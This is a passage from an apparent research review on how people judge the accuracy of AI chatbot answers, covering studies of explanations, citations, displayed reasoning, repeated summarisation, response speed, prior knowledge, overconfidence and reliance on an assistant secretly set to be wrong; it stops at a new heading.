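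Adding an explanation to a bare answer made people accept both right and wrong answers more often. The increase was larger for right answers, but Kim and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two increases, so the study gives no good evidence that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations also made people less inclined to look further. When Theta gave a correct answer without sources, 71.4% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if there was no explanation, and 28.2% if there was one.

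Some explanations contained a visible contradiction. Asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta wrongly answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put roughly half the continent's people in Brazil. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained such a contradiction, and none of the explanations for right answers did.

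Contradictions in explanations reduced overreliance, but only to a limited extent. Readers agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. They may have missed the contradictions because they didn't compare the numbers. The result is based on three questions, which may have differed from the others in more than their contradictions. No correct answer came with a contradictory explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether contradictions would also have led people to reject right answers.

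A model can also contradict itself from one reply to the next. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then revisit them with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling the chatbot that it was wrong. People changed their answers in only 3 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in 8. Their reasons for feeling surer included getting the same answer several times, and their reasons for feeling less sure included seeing ChatGPT change its answer. Judging an answer by its consistency is sensible when the model has been guessing, but not when it is repeating a popular misconception.

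### Sources that few people open

Sources had a different effect from explanations. When Theta gave no explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. This improvement in people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was statistically reliable. People's confidence in their final answers also rose whether Theta was right or wrong, though more when it was right.

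The improvement came mostly from people who opened them. Participants did so in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. The figures below combine responses with and without explanations:

| | Correct final answers when Theta was right | Correct final answers when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sources offered | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Sources offered but not opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
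| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

People who saw links but didn't open them did slightly better than people who saw none, by about 2 points when Theta was right and 5 when it was wrong. The links may not have caused this difference, because people chose whether to open them, and those who didn't may have been surer of the answer to begin with. The sources were also unusually good. They were all real and relevant, and tended to be accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong, so anyone who opened them had a fair chance of finding the mistake. Even so, most people who opened a source when Theta was wrong still gave the wrong answer.

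Participants also treated the mere presence of links as a sign of quality. Some wrote that Theta's answers were more credible when it supplied sources, and 29 said they had gone against Theta's answer when it gave none. A missing source is a useful warning only if a system leaves out sources more often when it is wrong, but in this experiment the researchers added and removed sources regardless of accuracy.

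Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested whether citations have to be relevant to affect trust, in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*. They asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Some were shown web pages that a search engine had found for that answer, and others were shown pages taken at random from earlier participants' questions.

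Citations raised trust, and one raised it as much as five. Random citations produced less trust than relevant ones but, according to Ding and colleagues, more than no citations. Each citation appeared only as a bracketed number, such as [1], and people had to hover over it to see the web address. They did this for just 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). For the other answers, they couldn't tell whether the citations were relevant, so they could only have been responding to the bracketed numbers.

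People who looked at a citation's address trusted the answer less. They may have looked because they already had doubts, or what they found may have lowered their trust. When participants inspected a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citation, so an irrelevant citation seems to raise trust only when users don't inspect it.

The experiment shows an effect on average trust, but not whether users could tell right answers from wrong ones, because the researchers didn't score the chatbot's answers. Its advantage is that people asked what they wanted to know, whereas Kim and colleagues set the questions. Moving a mouse over a number takes much less effort than reading a web page, so 9.8% is a generous estimate of the share of these answers that people checked.

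### Visible reasoning and newer models

Many current systems also display the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, or a summary of it. Developers present this as transparency, though earlier research found that the displayed reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. In *Explaining Too Much*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone had to consult an AI system at least once per problem. One group saw only the system's answer, a second saw the answer with a summary of the reasoning, and a third saw the full reasoning first and had to press a button to see the answer.

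Trust was higher when the answer came with reasoning. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.61 for the answer alone, 3.83 with a summary and 3.80 with the full reasoning. Participants also rated their confidence in their own final answer after each problem, and reasoning didn't make these ratings better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Their average AUC was 0.586 for the answer alone, 0.587 with a summary and 0.562 with the full reasoning. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

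The first two groups used GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, and the third used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model that shows its full reasoning. It is therefore useful to compare these AUCs with the figures of about 0.59 that Steyvers and colleagues found with much older models. On this evidence, people using newer models are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

It isn't a replication, though, because the earlier participants judged whether the model's answer was right, while these participants judged their own answers after discussing the problem with the model. Fernandes and colleagues also chose the problems so that both models got exactly five of the ten right, which made errors far more common than in ordinary use.

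The two groups that saw reasoning also rated their confidence in the model's answer, averaging 78 out of 100 with the full reasoning and 77 with the summary, although the model was right only half the time. In the group that saw the full reasoning, 35% described the AI as their main source of answers, and one wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested".

Participants who saw the full reasoning solved 5.5 problems on average, compared with 6.2 for those who saw only the answer. The reason is unclear because the full-reasoning group also used a different model and screen layout. The answer-only and summary groups are easier to compare because both used GPT-5. The summary raised participants' trust but didn't change how many problems they solved or how well they could tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

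### Text that has passed through several models

Readers increasingly see AI summaries of other AI systems' output, and summarising can remove the features they might use to judge the text. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied this in *Lost Before Translation* by giving a text to Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google model, and telling it to pass on the important parts. They then gave the result to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, and continued for 100 rounds.

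One text was a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries. After 100 rounds, it had shrunk to about 50 words and kept about 9 of the 26 details the researchers tracked. The city's name always survived, but quotations and most percentages soon disappeared. Hedges, such as a councilman's view that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one round.

Another test used ten short texts about artificial sweeteners. Their factual content was much the same, but their tone ranged from very tentative to extremely assertive, scoring between 2.4 and 7.2 on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. After 100 rounds, the model had moved them all close to 4.4 by making the tentative texts firmer and toning down the assertive ones. If the original tone had reflected the strength of the evidence, readers could have learned something from it, but they could learn almost nothing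 from the tone of the final texts.

People who read the final versions found them more credible and more polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts and saw less balance between points of view. Ghafouri and Ferrara did not test whether readers could still tell true claims from false ones, though removing hedges, quotations and attributions takes away much of what they would need to do so. The gain in credibility also complicates the finding about length, because the news story lost about three quarters of its words. A short text can evidently seem credible if it reads well. The moderate tone of all the final texts may also have helped, since it resembles the plain style that Wu and colleagues found most persuasive.

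Most text goes through far fewer than a hundred rounds, but much of the loss happened within the first 20, and a hedge can disappear the first time a model summarises a document. A reader may then see a firm statement and cannot tell that the original author was unsure.

### Speed and reputation

People also infer confidence from how quickly an answer arrives. In experiments by Colombatto and Fleming, participants watched an agent choose between two images and thought it was more confident when it responded faster. This was true for both humans and robots, though speed affected judgements of robots somewhat more. Participants also judged speed partly by comparison, so an agent seemed more confident if its previous few responses had been slow.

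People usually answer faster when they are surer, so speed is a reasonable cue when judging a person's answer. It is less reliable for a chatbot, because the delay also depends on how busy the servers are, how long the answer is and whether the user has switched on extra reasoning. A slow reply may mean the system has done more work on the question.

Participants rated how confident the agent seemed, so the experiments give only indirect evidence of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. In the image task, where participants could see the images, they rated the agent as more confident when it chose correctly (55 out of 100) than when it chose wrongly (45). In another experiment, which was closer to asking a chatbot a factual question, 59 people watched agents decide which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. The agents' speed still affected how confident they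 seemed, but whether they were right had no reliable effect.

Beliefs about a system's overall accuracy have a similar influence. In the last experiment, 57 people first watched two algorithms make choices and saw after each choice whether it was correct. One algorithm was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right 65% of the time, and participants no longer got feedback. They still attributed more confidence to the algorithm that had been more accurate at first.

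Such beliefs can also affect behaviour. In a version with 52 people, participants chose an image, saw what another agent had chosen, and could change their minds. They followed an algorithm's advice more often than another person's, although the same rules determined how accurate both advisers were.

A good reputation can be a sound reason to trust a system more on average. But the reputation is the same for every answer, so a reader can't use it to identify which ones are wrong.

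## When users' own knowledge catches an error

A reader who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can reject an answer that names Sydney, however long, confident or well sourced it is. Such knowledge lets the reader identify a particular wrong answer without a search, which a system's reputation can't do. But it helps only if the reader recalls the relevant fact while reading, and often they don't.

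### Missing an error about something one knows

Most people who hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", even though most of them know that Noah took the animals. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion and have studied it since 1981. The illusion depends on how closely the wrong name resembles the right one. Moses and Noah are both male leaders in the Bible, and people are much less likely to miss the error when the question names Nixon. A common explanation is that people compare a sentence with their memory only roughly, and look more closely only if the fit is poor.

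When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses, rather than Noah, took on the ark, the traditional account is that "two" comes to mind at once and only slow, effortful thinking can correct it. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) tested this by asking people for two responses to each question. In the first experiment, 100 Americans answered 20 multiple-choice trivia questions, half of which contained a wrong name or word. One question was who found the glass slipper that Snow White left at the ball. The options always included "This question can't be answered in this form". People first had five seconds to respond while also memorising a pattern of crosses, which left them little capacity for reflection. They then saw the question again with no time limit. They rated their confidence after each response.

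Participants caught 20% of the errors at first and 36% after taking their time. Ignorance can't explain many of the misses, because their final answers to the undistorted questions were 92% correct. In a 2021 experiment by Speckmann and Unkelbach, also cited by Beucler and colleagues, people fell for the illusion 54% of the time. The rate was still 52% after excluding cases where a later test suggested that the person didn't know the relevant fact.

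People didn't always need slow thought to notice the error. When they ended with the right response to a distorted question, it had also been their first response 46% of the time. This fell to 28% when they had a four-second limit and a harder pattern to memorise.

People who missed an error were also less confident in their answers. Average confidence was 72% for wrong first answers to distorted questions, compared with 90% for correct answers to ordinary questions. The gap was similar in two further experiments. Beucler and colleagues infer that the correct name becomes partly active in memory even when people miss the error.

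Such a doubt gives a chatbot user only a weak warning. Much of the drop in confidence came from people who went on to correct themselves. Those who stuck with the wrong answer were only slightly less confident than usual, and in the first experiment this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded "Don't know" responses. Confidence of 72% is very high for answers that were all wrong. These people were also on the alert, because the instructions had told them that some questions were impossible to answer.

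The third experiment, with 200 people, compared close substitutes such as Moses with more distant ones such as Goliath. Given unlimited time, people caught 30% of the close substitutes and 47% of the distant ones. A chatbot's error resembles the close kind when it confuses two similar people or two treaties from the same decade. But none of these participants read AI answers, and the errors were in questions, where people may be less inclined to look for them.

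### Does repetition override knowledge?

Fazio and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that knowledge often fails to protect people from the illusory truth effect, in which a false claim feels truer the second time. Reading that a sari is the short plaid skirt worn by Scots made people more inclined to believe it later, even if they could correctly name the kilt when asked. A second experiment found the effect again when 40 other students answered "true" or "untrue" instead of using a six-point scale, according to Pacific Standard's *The Persuasive Power of Repeated Falsehoods*. Fazio and colleagues called this failure to use what one knows "knowledge neglect".

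To work out how this happens, they compared two models that use the same three probabilities. $K$ is the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, $F$ is the chance that ease of processing leads them to say "true", and $G$ is the chance that they say "true" when guessing.

In the knowledge-first model, the person begins by searching their memory. If they find the relevant fact, they answer correctly and ease has no influence. If they don't, they say "true" when the statement feels easy, and otherwise guess. In the ease-first model, a person who finds the statement easy says "true" straight away. They search their memory only if it doesn't feel easy, and guess if the search fails. The chance of wrongly accepting a false statement is therefore

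$$\text{knowledge first: } (1-K)\,[F+(1-F)\,G]$$

$$\text{ease first: } F+(1-F)(1-K)\,G$$

The two models give the same result for a true statement. In both, the person says "false" only if they retrieve no relevant knowledge, the statement doesn't feel easy to process, and they guess wrongly. The order of those steps makes no difference. Only statements that people know are false can show which model is right.

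Suppose that repetition raises $F$ from 10% to 20%, that people guess "true" half the time, and that they retrieve the relevant fact 90% of the time for well-known matters and never for obscure ones. The models then predict these proportions of "true" responses:

| Statement | Seen for the first time | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Obscure falsehood, either model | 55% | 60% |
| Well-known falsehood, knowledge first | 5.5% | 6% |
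| Well-known falsehood, ease first | 14.5% | 24% |
| Well-known truth, either model | 95.5% | 96% |

Repeating a well-known falsehood would raise belief in it by half a point if people consulted their knowledge first, and by 9.5 points if they first went by how easy the statement was to process. The data that Fazio and colleagues collected fitted the ease-first model better.

*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (Shechter and Klauer, 2025) disputes this conclusion on two grounds. First, Fazio and colleagues counted a falsehood as "known" if 60% of people in an earlier test had answered correctly, so many participants may not have known the answer. Second, $F$ and $G$ appear in the knowledge-first model only in the combination $F+(1-F)G$, so many different pairs of values fit the data equally well and no experiment of this kind can estimate them separately.

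Shechter and Klauer rebuilt the model to avoid this problem. They also allowed for the possibility that people retrieve knowledge less often for false statements than for true ones. A false statement matches what is in memory less closely than a true one does, and the reader must then notice the conflict, which people also fail to do in the Moses example. Shechter and Klauer reanalysed seven earlier data sets and found that the two models did about equally well.

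They then ran two experiments, with 324 people in total. In the first, 198 people rated how interesting 60 statements were, then judged whether those and 60 new ones were true or false. Some of the falsehoods were made implausible so that almost everyone would know they were wrong. Repetition made people slightly more likely to accept even these, by 0.17 standard deviations, but it had a larger effect on plausible falsehoods (0.25) and true statements (0.37). The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, and the ease-first model fitted them badly.

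In the second experiment, 126 students in Germany read a hint before each statement. For instance, before judging whether a helicopter is an aeroplane without an engine, some read that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't, while others read something irrelevant. Useful hints made the students much better at telling true statements from false ones, but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fit the data better than the other model, although it didn't pass the paper's own test of fit either (p = .001). Both models predict that repetition affects false statements more than true ones, but it affected the true ones more.

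The 2025 results make it hard to maintain that ease generally comes before knowledge, but the evidence for the alternative comes mainly from one experiment with unusually absurd falsehoods. The dispute matters less than it may seem for someone reading an AI answer, because both models allow knowledge to fail and imply that people are most vulnerable to falsehoods when they know little. The balance between ease and knowledge may also change with age. *Competing cues* (Brashier, Umanath and colleagues, 2017) found that older adults relied on their knowledge even when false claims were easy to process. *When false claims are repeated, we start to believe they are true* (Warren, 2019) describes research suggesting that deliberately checking claims against one's own knowledge gives some protection against repeated falsehoods.

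### How well people judge news

People do much better with news headlines. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay combined 67 articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true news and of news that fact-checkers had found false. On average, participants rated the true news as more accurate by 1.12 standard deviations (Cohen's d, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.22). Of the 303 estimates, 298 showed higher accuracy ratings for true news.

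To compare this with the studies of AI answers, it helps to convert it to an AUC. If ratings of true and false items both follow normal curves with the same spread, then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.79) \approx 0.79$$

where $\Phi$ gives the proportion of a standard normal curve that lies below a value. (That 0.79 appears twice is a coincidence.) The confidence interval for d corresponds to an AUC between 0.76 and 0.81. The conversion is rough. In particular, if a study calculated its standard deviations from each person's average over several headlines, they will be smaller than those for single ratings, and the AUC for a single headline will be lower than 0.79.

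Even so, it is well above the roughly 0.59 that Steyvers and colleagues found for people reading language models' default explanations. This is probably partly because false news often looks different from true news. Pfänder and Altay cite research showing that it tends to be more sensational, surprising and politically slanted, which can put readers on guard even if they know nothing about the event. A chatbot, by contrast, gives a wrong date in the same tone as a right one. Fact-checkers also choose which stories to examine, and a false story that attracts their attention may be easier to doubt than a routine mistake.

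Participants in these studies also had some background knowledge, because many of the headlines were about national politics or COVID-19, which most adults had been hearing about for years. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar field, such as the tax treatment of a foreign pension, has no such background, so the AUC of 0.79 for headlines doesn't predict how well that person will do.

People may also approach news more warily than a chatbot's answers. They were 0.32 standard deviations better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. Many studies presented headlines as Facebook posts, which Pfänder and Altay suggest may encourage doubt. A chatbot's answer to a question the reader has just asked may not have that effect.

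### Small and large errors in AI answers

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how well people notice false AI answers with and without search results. They used 54 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, leaving out obscure and polarising topics. For each question, the language models GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 supplied an accurate answer, one with a minor error and one with a major error. The 560 participants, all US residents, each rated nine answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). A third saw only the answers, while the others also saw three Google results or had to search for themselves.

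The AUCs below are rough conversions from the average ratings and their spread:

| What people saw | Accurate answer | Minor error | Major error | AUC, minor errors | AUC, major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Answer and three search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Answer and their own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

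For major errors, people without search results did about as well as people judging news. For minor errors, they did only a little better than the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' study. All these AUCs are somewhat higher than they would be for single answers, because they are based on each person's average rating of the three answers of each kind that they saw.

The search results contained at least one correct answer about 90% of the time, so the improvement in the lower rows gives some idea of what people missed when they relied on their own knowledge. Even with no search results, people gave major errors an average rating of 3.01, in the middle of the scale, so they doubted these answers but did not clearly reject them.

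Participants did sense that minor errors were harder to judge. Without search results, their confidence in their own ratings averaged 3.91 out of 5 for accurate answers, 3.74 for major errors and 3.53 for minor ones. Participants who enjoy analytical thinking gave lower accuracy ratings than others to major errors but not to minor ones, yet they were more confident in all their ratings. Enjoying analytical thinking apparently doesn't help much when someone lacks the knowledge needed to spot the mistake.

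### Errors that contradict nothing the reader knows

Whether a reader can catch an error depends more on what they already know than on the size of the error. If a chatbot says that Henry I was born in Ohio, anyone who knows he was a medieval English king will see the error. If it says "Kent", most readers know nothing that conflicts with it, and thinking harder won't help them. A small error in a dose can be dangerous, yet only someone who knows the usual dose will notice it. When an error contradicts another part of the same answer, as with the South American population figures in Kim and colleagues' experiment, a reader can catch it with arithmetic alone.

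A simple calculation shows how much this limits readers. Let $c$ be the proportion of a system's errors that contradict something the reader knows, and $s$ the proportion of those that the reader notices. The reader then catches a proportion $cs$ of all the errors. Suppose they give each caught error a lower rating than any correct answer, and rate everything else alike. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = cs + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-cs) = \tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}cs$$

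People who took their time with the Moses questions noticed 36% of the errors. If half of an AI system's errors contradict something a reader knows, and the reader notices those at the same rate, the reader catches 18% of all errors and has an AUC of 0.59. The figure of one half is invented, so the match with Steyvers and colleagues' result proves nothing. But readers can evidently have a low AUC without being careless. To reach 0.79, the same reader would have to catch 58% of all errors, which is impossible if only half of them contradict anything the reader knows.

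Users with more expertise should catch more errors, because they know more facts that an error might contradict and probably recall those facts more readily. Steyvers and colleagues found that feeling knowledgeable was a poor substitute for expertise when people judged GPT-3.5's answers.

### Academics using chatbots for their own research

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed people with more relevant knowledge. They asked 16 academic researchers to think aloud while they spent half an hour using AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity for a task they had already planned. The tasks included finding literature, summarising papers and answering questions about a topic.

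All 16 participants used what they already knew to judge a response's accuracy. Two became suspicious when a claim didn't fit what they knew of the work it was attributed to. One, who had looked at a paper before, noticed that the summary named the model GPT-4 when the paper had used GPT-4V, a version that handles images. This participant also noticed that a list had merged two of the paper's items. Someone who hadn't seen the paper could not have found these small errors by reading the summary.

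Familiarity could also lead users to trust an answer. A researcher who recognised the concept of intersectionality and associated it with the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw was ready to build on the AI's suggestion without checking it further. Recognising a concept is some evidence that it exists and is relevant, but little evidence that the rest of the answer is right.

People had less to go on when the material was new to them. Some became more cautious. One admitted to accepting unfamiliar information if it sounded plausible, and another responded to a method they had never heard of with "So this is, I guess, useful". Several got a suggested source whose title fit but which did not support the point. Their knowledge of the field didn't reveal this, because the title was consistent with what they knew, so they found out only by opening the source.

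Visani Scozzi and colleagues had no answer key, so they could record the errors participants noticed but not how many went unnoticed. Not all the participants were experts on what they asked about, and ten of the 16 had been working on their topic for a year or less. The study therefore gives a good idea of how users' knowledge exposes an error, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

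### Rejecting correct answers

A user's own beliefs can also be wrong. Someone who is sure that the sun looks yellow from space will take the correct answer, "white", for a mistake. People who overrate what they know may reject correct answers more often.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, studied this with 249 people and difficult logic problems, each with four possible answers. Participants chose an answer, saw an AI system's advice, and could then change their minds. In each batch of six problems, the advice was right four times and wrong twice. Afterwards, people estimated how many of the six they had got right in the end. The researchers divided them into those who had overrated their score, those who had judged it correctly and those who had underrated it:

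| First batch of problems | Overrated their score | Judged it correctly | Underrated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 45% | 61% | 72% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 32% | 53% | 50% |
| Switched when they were wrong and the AI was right | 27% | 58% | 65% |
| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 27% | 41% | 67% |

People who overrated themselves switched to the AI's answer less often. They answered 45% of questions correctly, but would have answered 67% correctly if they had followed the AI's advice every time. He et al. describe this as underreliance caused by an illusion of competence.

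In the bottom row, these participants appear to have given up 73% of their own correct answers when the AI was wrong, which is odd for people who switched in only 32% of all disagreements. If they were just stubborn, they should have kept more of those answers. But the AI was wrong only twice per batch, so many participants may have had no correct answer to defend, and counting them as zero may have lowered the average share of correct answers kept. In any case, that average rests on very few decisions per person.

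A more serious problem with the comparison is that the measure of overrating depends partly on whether people took good advice. He and colleagues subtracted each person's actual score from their estimated score, and accepting correct advice raises the actual score. For example, two people might both expect to get four problems right. One rejects correct advice, scores three and counts as overrating themselves. The other accepts it, scores five and counts as underrating themselves. They would fall into different groups despite giving the same estimate, and the groups would differ in how much they relied on the AI. The method therefore creates some of the link between overrating oneself and relying less on the AI.

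Other research does suggest that people's opinion of their own ability matters. He and colleagues cite a study of a strategy game in which players who considered themselves very familiar with the subject reported more trust in an intelligent assistant but relied on it less. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites work by Ma and colleagues in which people whose self-confidence was better calibrated used an AI's advice more rationally.

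A tutorial in He and colleagues' experiment partly tested cause and effect. Fifty people who had overrated themselves worked through four more problems and received the correct answers, with explanations of any mistakes. They then estimated their own scores more accurately on the next batch. But the share of disagreements in which they switched to the AI's answer rose only from 31% to 36%, which could easily be due to chance.

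## How people decide to accept, rethink or check

A reader who doubts an AI answer can think again, look the answer up, question the chatbot further or accept the answer anyway. The tutorial in He and colleagues' experiment suggests that better monitoring doesn't always change behaviour. Psychologists have a method for observing how people act on a feeling about an answer, but they have used it mostly with answers that people produced themselves.

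### The feeling of rightness

Suppose that a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and that the bat is $1.00 more expensive than the ball. When asked for the price of the ball, most people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Anyone who checks "10 cents" can find the mistake in a few seconds, so why do so many people not check it?

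Ackerman and Thompson (2017) describe Thompson's 2009 proposal that quick, intuitive thinking produces an answer together with a feeling of rightness, the sense that the first answer to come to mind is correct. In this account, the strength of that feeling determines whether people go on to think harder.

In 2011 Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook tested this idea with what is now called the two-response method. People gave the first answer that came to mind and rated how right it felt. They then considered the same problem again for as long as they liked and gave a final answer. The stronger the feeling that the first answer was right, the less time people spent rethinking and the less often they changed their answer.

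The method works only if people's first response is the first answer they thought of. In *Meta-Reasoning*, a 2017 review, Ackerman and Thompson list the usual precautions. Researchers ask people to confirm that it was, and often set a deadline or a second task to prevent reflection, as Beucler and colleagues did with the Moses questions. There is also good evidence that giving a quick answer first doesn't change the final one.

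People can have a strong feeling of rightness about a wrong answer. Answers that come to mind quickly, such as "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem, feel right whether or not they are. Thompson points out that ease is a poor guide to how difficult a problem is, so people may base bad decisions on intuitions they hold confidently. They rethink the answers that feel doubtful, which aren't always the ones that need rethinking.

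Ackerman and Thompson describe this feeling as one in a series of judgements. They compare monitoring to a thermostat, which measures the temperature and can turn a furnace on or off. Before starting on a problem, people judge whether they can solve it, and may then try, give up or look for help. While working, they keep updating their confidence in their best answer so far. At the end, they decide whether to give that answer, say "I don't know" or ask someone else.

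People also lower their standards as time passes. Early on, they usually give an answer only if they are confident in it, but later their confidence in the answer they give can be as low as 20%, even when they could have said "I don't know". Some experiments have also found a "feeling of error" after wrong answers. Participants could not correct their answers, so it isn't clear whether this feeling leads people to think again.

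### When the first answer comes from a machine

Ackerman and Thompson's account is about people's own reasoning, so applying it to chatbots takes some inference. One likely difference is when people seek help. Someone who feels unable to solve a problem may look for help, but getting it used to take some effort, such as phoning a colleague. Asking a chatbot takes seconds, so people can ask before they have tried. They then have no first answer of their own, so they have no feeling of rightness about it and can't notice that the chatbot's answer is different.

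When people read a chatbot's answer, any feeling of rightness rests on different cues than when they think of an answer themselves. People think of an answer faster partly because they know it well, but their speed in understanding a chatbot's sentence depends largely on how it is written. Timing can also affect judgements of supplied answers. Ackerman and Thompson mention research in which people judged proposed solutions to anagrams, and changing the delay before the solution appeared affected how certain they were.

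Rethinking may also be less useful when the answer is a fact the person never learned. Someone who doubts the answer "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem can work out the right one from the question, but checking an unfamiliar fact requires an outside source, which takes more effort than redoing a sum.

A person who settles for a doubtful answer after several minutes of work knows that it is doubtful. A chatbot gives a finished answer at the start, when the reader's standard is still high, and that answer may read well enough to meet the standard. No experiment has yet tested this directly. A test would have people rate their own first answer, then read and rate the chatbot's.

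### An assistant secretly set to be wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments on what people do when an AI answer is available. The 1,372 participants each worked on seven problems like the one about the bat and ball, with a tempting wrong answer and a correct one that takes a little thought. They made 9,593 attempts in total. ChatGPT, running the 2024 model GPT-4o, was available beside the problems. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each problem, with a short explanation.

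In the first experiment, 121 people had no assistant and 238 could use one as they wished. Those without an assistant answered 45.8% of the problems correctly. Those with access answered 71.0% correctly when the assistant was set to be right, which is 25 points higher, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, which is 14 points lower (15 in the paper's abstract).

These figures include trials on which people ignored the assistant. They opened the chat on only about 54% of trials. A simple calculation suggests how the 71% arose. If people who left the chat closed did as well as the group without an assistant, and the others simply followed its advice at the observed rate of 92.7%, then

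$$\text{accuracy} = 0.456 \times 0.458 + 0.544 \times 0.927 \approx 0.71$$

which matches the result. So access to the assistant seems to have made little difference to people who didn't use it.

Press accounts give different rates for how often people followed the wrong answers because the paper contains more than one. When people opened the chat and the assistant was wrong, they followed its answer in 79.8% of trials in the first experiment and 73.2% across all three. Across the three experiments, they rejected the wrong answer and found the right one in 19.7% of these trials, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong in 7.1%. In the first experiment, people followed the wrong answer in about 42% of all trials with a wrong assistant, including those in which they didn't ask it anything.

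Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for following an AI's wrong answer, and define it as adopting the AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with "cognitive offloading", in which people delegate part of a task but keep thinking about it. However, their experiments recorded people's answers but not how closely they scrutinized the output, so someone who thought hard and still found the wrong explanation convincing counts as having surrendered.

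Someone who gives the same wrong answer as the assistant might have made that mistake alone, because the assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first. People who consulted a wrong assistant were right at most 20% of the time, compared with 46% for those working alone. If the two sets of people and problems were otherwise similar, the assistant turned a right answer into a wrong one in roughly 26 of every 100 such cases. That is a serious effect, but much smaller than the error rate of at least 80% suggests. Asking for a first answer before opening the chat would have separated the people the assistant misled from those who already had the same wrong answer.

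Access to the assistant also raised confidence. At the end of the first experiment, people who had it were on average 77.0% confident in their answers, compared with 65.3% for those who didn't. Among them, people who had received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after each problem. Their ratings averaged 82.2% when the assistant was available and 77.5% when it wasn't, and did not differ reliably between trials where the assistant was right and trials where it was wrong. Confidence was still somewhat informative, since each additional 10 points went with 22% higher odds of being correct.

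### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. On a problem without the assistant, 32.6% of them answered correctly, compared with 46.9% of participants who had no time limit. Among time-limited participants who used the assistant at least twice, 71.3% answered correctly when the assistant was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. With correct help, they did better than people who worked alone without a time limit.

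The third experiment had 450 participants. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every problem whether they were right. This group rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often.

Accepting an answer can be treated as high confidence in it and rejecting it as low confidence. The AUC is then one half plus half the difference between the two acceptance rates:

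| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.56 |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.53 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | 0.48 |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.54 |
| Third, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 0.67 |

People who received pay and feedback were the best at deciding which of the assistant's answers to follow. People in the first experiment were also reliably better than chance, but only slightly. The AUC under time pressure was 0.48, but the difference between the two conditions of the second experiment was not statistically significant, so this result doesn't show that time pressure made people worse at deciding. The researchers also counted a missed deadline as a wrong answer, which makes the time-pressure results harder to interpret.

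The third experiment always combined pay with feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. Pay gives people a reason to make an effort, while feedback shows them that the assistant makes mistakes. Together they probably also improved people's own reasoning, since people working without the assistant were right 64.2% of the time when they got pay and feedback, and 42.4% when they got neither. People with pay and feedback did about as well with the assistant (63.3%) as without it, because they had become good enough at the problems that help from a system wrong half the time didn't raise their average accuracy.

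In the experiments, people who trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often, while those who scored higher on a short reasoning test or enjoyed thinking hard were more likely to resist them.

### Is it sensible to defer?

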